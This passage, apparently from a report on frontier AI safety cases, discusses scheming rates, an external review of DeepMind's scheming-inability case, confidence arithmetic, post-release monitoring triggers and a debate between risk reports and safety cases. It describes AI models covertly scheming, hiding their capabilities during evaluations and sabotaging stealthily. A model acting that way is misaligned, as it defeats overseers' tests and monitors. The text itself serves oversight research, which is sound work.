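The outline is still far from a usable safety case. It covers only two hazards, its evidence comes from separate studies rather than from one model, and it does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 1% held in ordinary use, a model would scheme in 10,000 of every million tasks. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, so a developer would need evidence from real use as well as tests.

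### How laboratory practice compares

AI laboratories already do some of what the critics want. Google compares new versions of a model after post-training, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic regularly reassesses models that customers already use. The August 2026 report's argument against hidden misalignment also drew on how the company had trained its models, the kind of evidence from development that Feakins and colleagues say is missing.

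There is less evidence that hazards shape design. The laboratories' thresholds mostly trigger protection around a model, such as stronger security for its weights, monitoring or filters. None of the policies requires approval before ordinary pre-training, when the developer can still easily choose different data. Feakins and colleagues also want managers to consider new architectures before development begins. Their example is a model that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. Once a company has spent months training such a model, it has a strong reason to keep it.

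Laboratories can make such choices voluntarily, and Anthropic published research in 2025 on filtering weapons-related material from pre-training data. But laboratories do not always act on the hazards they know about. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no test for it. The critique is therefore mostly right about design and less fair about later stages.

### An outside review of a DeepMind case

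In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

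The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested the premises in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which answered some questions beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The goal is a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers call each specific doubt a "defeater", and the developer must refute it, fix the problem or openly accept the risk. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases"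 against its most important assumptions.

The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. It also described its weak points more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. But the reviewers could not tell whether Google had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as research. It did not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

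The case also lacked a description of the system in use, so the reviewers drew up their own. It had eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can intervene. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google's tests covered only one of these, the language model itself. A model that seems unaware of its circumstances in a short test may learn a lot about them from months of stored notes and company documents.

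The reviewers disputed the first premise by citing accidents that caused great damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is good because a model that can change widely used software might need only one bad change to get through. Knight Capital's loss, however, was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Neither case involved scheming, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail but not how often it would miss deliberate sabotage.

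The reviewers weighed the evidence for the second premise by asking how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because it sometimes hides what it can do. A failure then raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to only 61%. The reviewers gave no such numbers because they considered them too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The case also gave no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

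According to one of the counter-cases, which supports the York critique, tests of a product cannot justify a high-risk deployment unless the company also shows that it controls changes, protects its test software and has people with the authority to stop a release. The reviewers found no hazard log or estimate of the remaining risk in the published material, though Google may have had both internally.

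The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if Google intended the case as research. Their recommendations are useful either way. They say developers should state which decision a case supports, describe the whole system and its users, publish the conditions that would make the case invalid, and give trusted reviewers access to hazard logs and test records. They also want the company, rather than named employees, listed as the author, partly because people find personal criticism hard to give and receive.

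The review took about four person-months, which is a lot for a company that wants to release a model in weeks. But the team had found many of the main problems after the first reading. A laboratory or regulator could start with a short review and send back a case with obvious gaps before starting a full review.

### How sure can a safety case be?

Even if every step in a safety case looks reasonable, small doubts can add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through how this happens in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within another five, and switching the model off within one more.

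Each of the three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. Adding the assumption that the three steps together are enough makes seven components. If they are independent and the confidence in each is *p*, the confidence in the whole claim is *p*⁷. For this to reach 95%, *p* has to be about 99.3%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, gives almost the same answer.

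A full safety case is much larger. If it had 70 components of this kind, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 60% confidence in the whole case. Reaching 95% would require about 99.93% confidence in each, which seems unrealistic for claims about how people will respond to attacks nobody has seen yet.

Barrett and colleagues point out a serious flaw in the calculation. Every extra component lowers the total, so a careful case can score worse than a careless one that leaves components out. The components are also not really independent, because the same staff and budget may support several of them. Developers can also support the same claim with separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being right, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is right is 99%.

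Barrett and colleagues also had language models play a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but the panel can make the same mistake every time. The numbers are probably most useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first.

### Keeping a case current

Nobody can fully verify the seven-day claim before release, because it describes what the company will do later. Past incidents give some idea of how long fixes take. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update in about five days, but Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractors' platforms for about eleven months, and a safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong throughout that time.

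Buhl and colleagues recommend measuring the facts that a safety case depends on. If a developer assumes that a model refuses a certain share of dangerous requests, it should track the actual share after release. It should also decide in advance what would require a new version of the case, such as a new way to evade the safeguards.

The reviewers of the DeepMind case ask for similar triggers and for a way to feed near misses back into the hazard log. They also want measurable limits on a case's validity, such as the model version, the setting and the level of ability. Google had said its conclusion would hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable test for this. The reviewers note that a company may spend those months improving the abilities that the case assumes are absent. For example, better planning makes a model more useful and can also make it stealthier.

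Barrett and colleagues observe that nobody can be sure a monitor will recognise an attack that nobody has imagined, though developers often propose monitoring as the answer to unknown attacks. They suggest emphasising resilience more. For a laboratory, this could mean limiting what any one copy of a model can access and practising how to withdraw it.

### Does writing a safety case harm judgement?

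In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to making safety cases the main form of disclosure. He argues that researchers who have to write a safety case will start looking for reasons to call a model safe. The company would probably release the model even if they failed, so they would also be under pressure to make it look good. He prefers risk reports that collect the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would then review these reports.

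Greenblatt also discusses the main objection, that developers should have to prove their models safe. When evidence is scarce, reporting that a company cannot show its model is safe suggests a pause, while reporting no strong evidence of danger suggests going ahead. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he expects them to respond with poor safety cases and doubts that outsiders' complaints would stop them from going ahead. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, with criticism alongside it.

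One reader replied that a change of name would hardly make employees more willing to write about extreme dangers. On another copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a reader commented that companies will probably tie safety cases to new releases, whereas risk reports need not depend on them. Another comment was that the comparison would change if somebody could block research or a release because of a weak case. This last point matters most because Greenblatt's objection assumes that a failed case has no consequences.

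Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is criticising bad ones. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't solve the problem of incentives. Barrett and colleagues accept that authors will be biased and compare them to defence lawyers. They propose appointing challengers to find flaws, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it.

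Anthropic's August report combines both approaches. It makes a structured argument that risk is low, but it also discloses the filter failure, describes an unreleased model and raises the company's risk rating. This is some evidence that a broad report can include bad news. It comes from one company whose policy required much of the content, so it is weak evidence about how other laboratories would behave.

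### What each tradition could borrow

The table applies the four tests of a checkpoint (a name, a record, a criterion and the power to stop the work) to how each approach deals with possible harm to people. Each cell lists the tests the approach passes at that stage.

| Stage | CRISP-DM | CRISP-ML(Q) | AMLAS | Laboratory practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Record only, of risks to the project | Record only, of risks to the application | All four, for hazards found in the wider safety analysis | Name, record and criterion, through threat models and thresholds |
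| Data and training | None | Record only, of risks in each task | All four, through data requirements and internal tests | Name and record; criterion and stop mainly at the highest thresholds |
| Evaluation before release | Record only, because the criteria are commercial | Name, record and stop; the team sets the criterion | All four, with little on attackers | All four at Google and OpenAI, in loose terms; mainly name and record at Anthropic |
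| Internal use | No stage | No separate stage, but a gradual rollout | No separate stage | Name and record; few rules that stop use in advance |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Name, record and criterion; nobody has the job of stopping the model | Name, record and criterion; a fallback, but nobody owns the decision to use it | Name and record; the system's designers set the criterion | Name and record; no common trigger for withdrawal |
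| Updates | A trigger for the update, but no required re-test | Name, record and stop; the team sets the criterion | All four, if the team repeats the affected stages | Name and record; full reassessment mainly after a large gain in ability |

Laboratories could borrow drift triggers from machine learning engineering. If a safety case assumes that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the laboratory could send 1,000 saved test requests through the filter every day on every platform where people use the model. About ten should get through. If 25 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a named person should restrict access until staff find the cause. This test could have revealed the fault on the contractors' platforms on the first day, because the filters there would have blocked none of the requests.

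Laboratories could adopt the hazard log from safety engineering. Each entry would list the hazard, its causes, the controls, the person responsible and the remaining risk. An entry for sycophancy in early 2025 would have shown OpenAI that it had no test for a known hazard. The log should begin before pre-training, when laboratories can still control a hazard by using different data.

Teams that follow CRISP-DM or CRISP-ML(Q) could adapt the laboratories' capability thresholds. For a bank, a change in what a model is allowed to do often matters more than a change in how capable it is. The bank could decide in advance to require a new threat model, an outside review and a tested fallback before its fraud model may block cards instead of only flagging payments. It could also copy Google's alert thresholds and start the review while the model is still in a small trial, so that automatic blocking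 is checked before the business depends on it.

Safety engineers could use capability thresholds too. In AMLAS, the team defines a component's task at the start, which works for a detector that only detects stop signs. A general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody planned, so a hazard analysis from the start of the project can become incomplete even if the intended use stays the same. Engineers could test regularly for new dangerous abilities and reopen the analysis when they find one.
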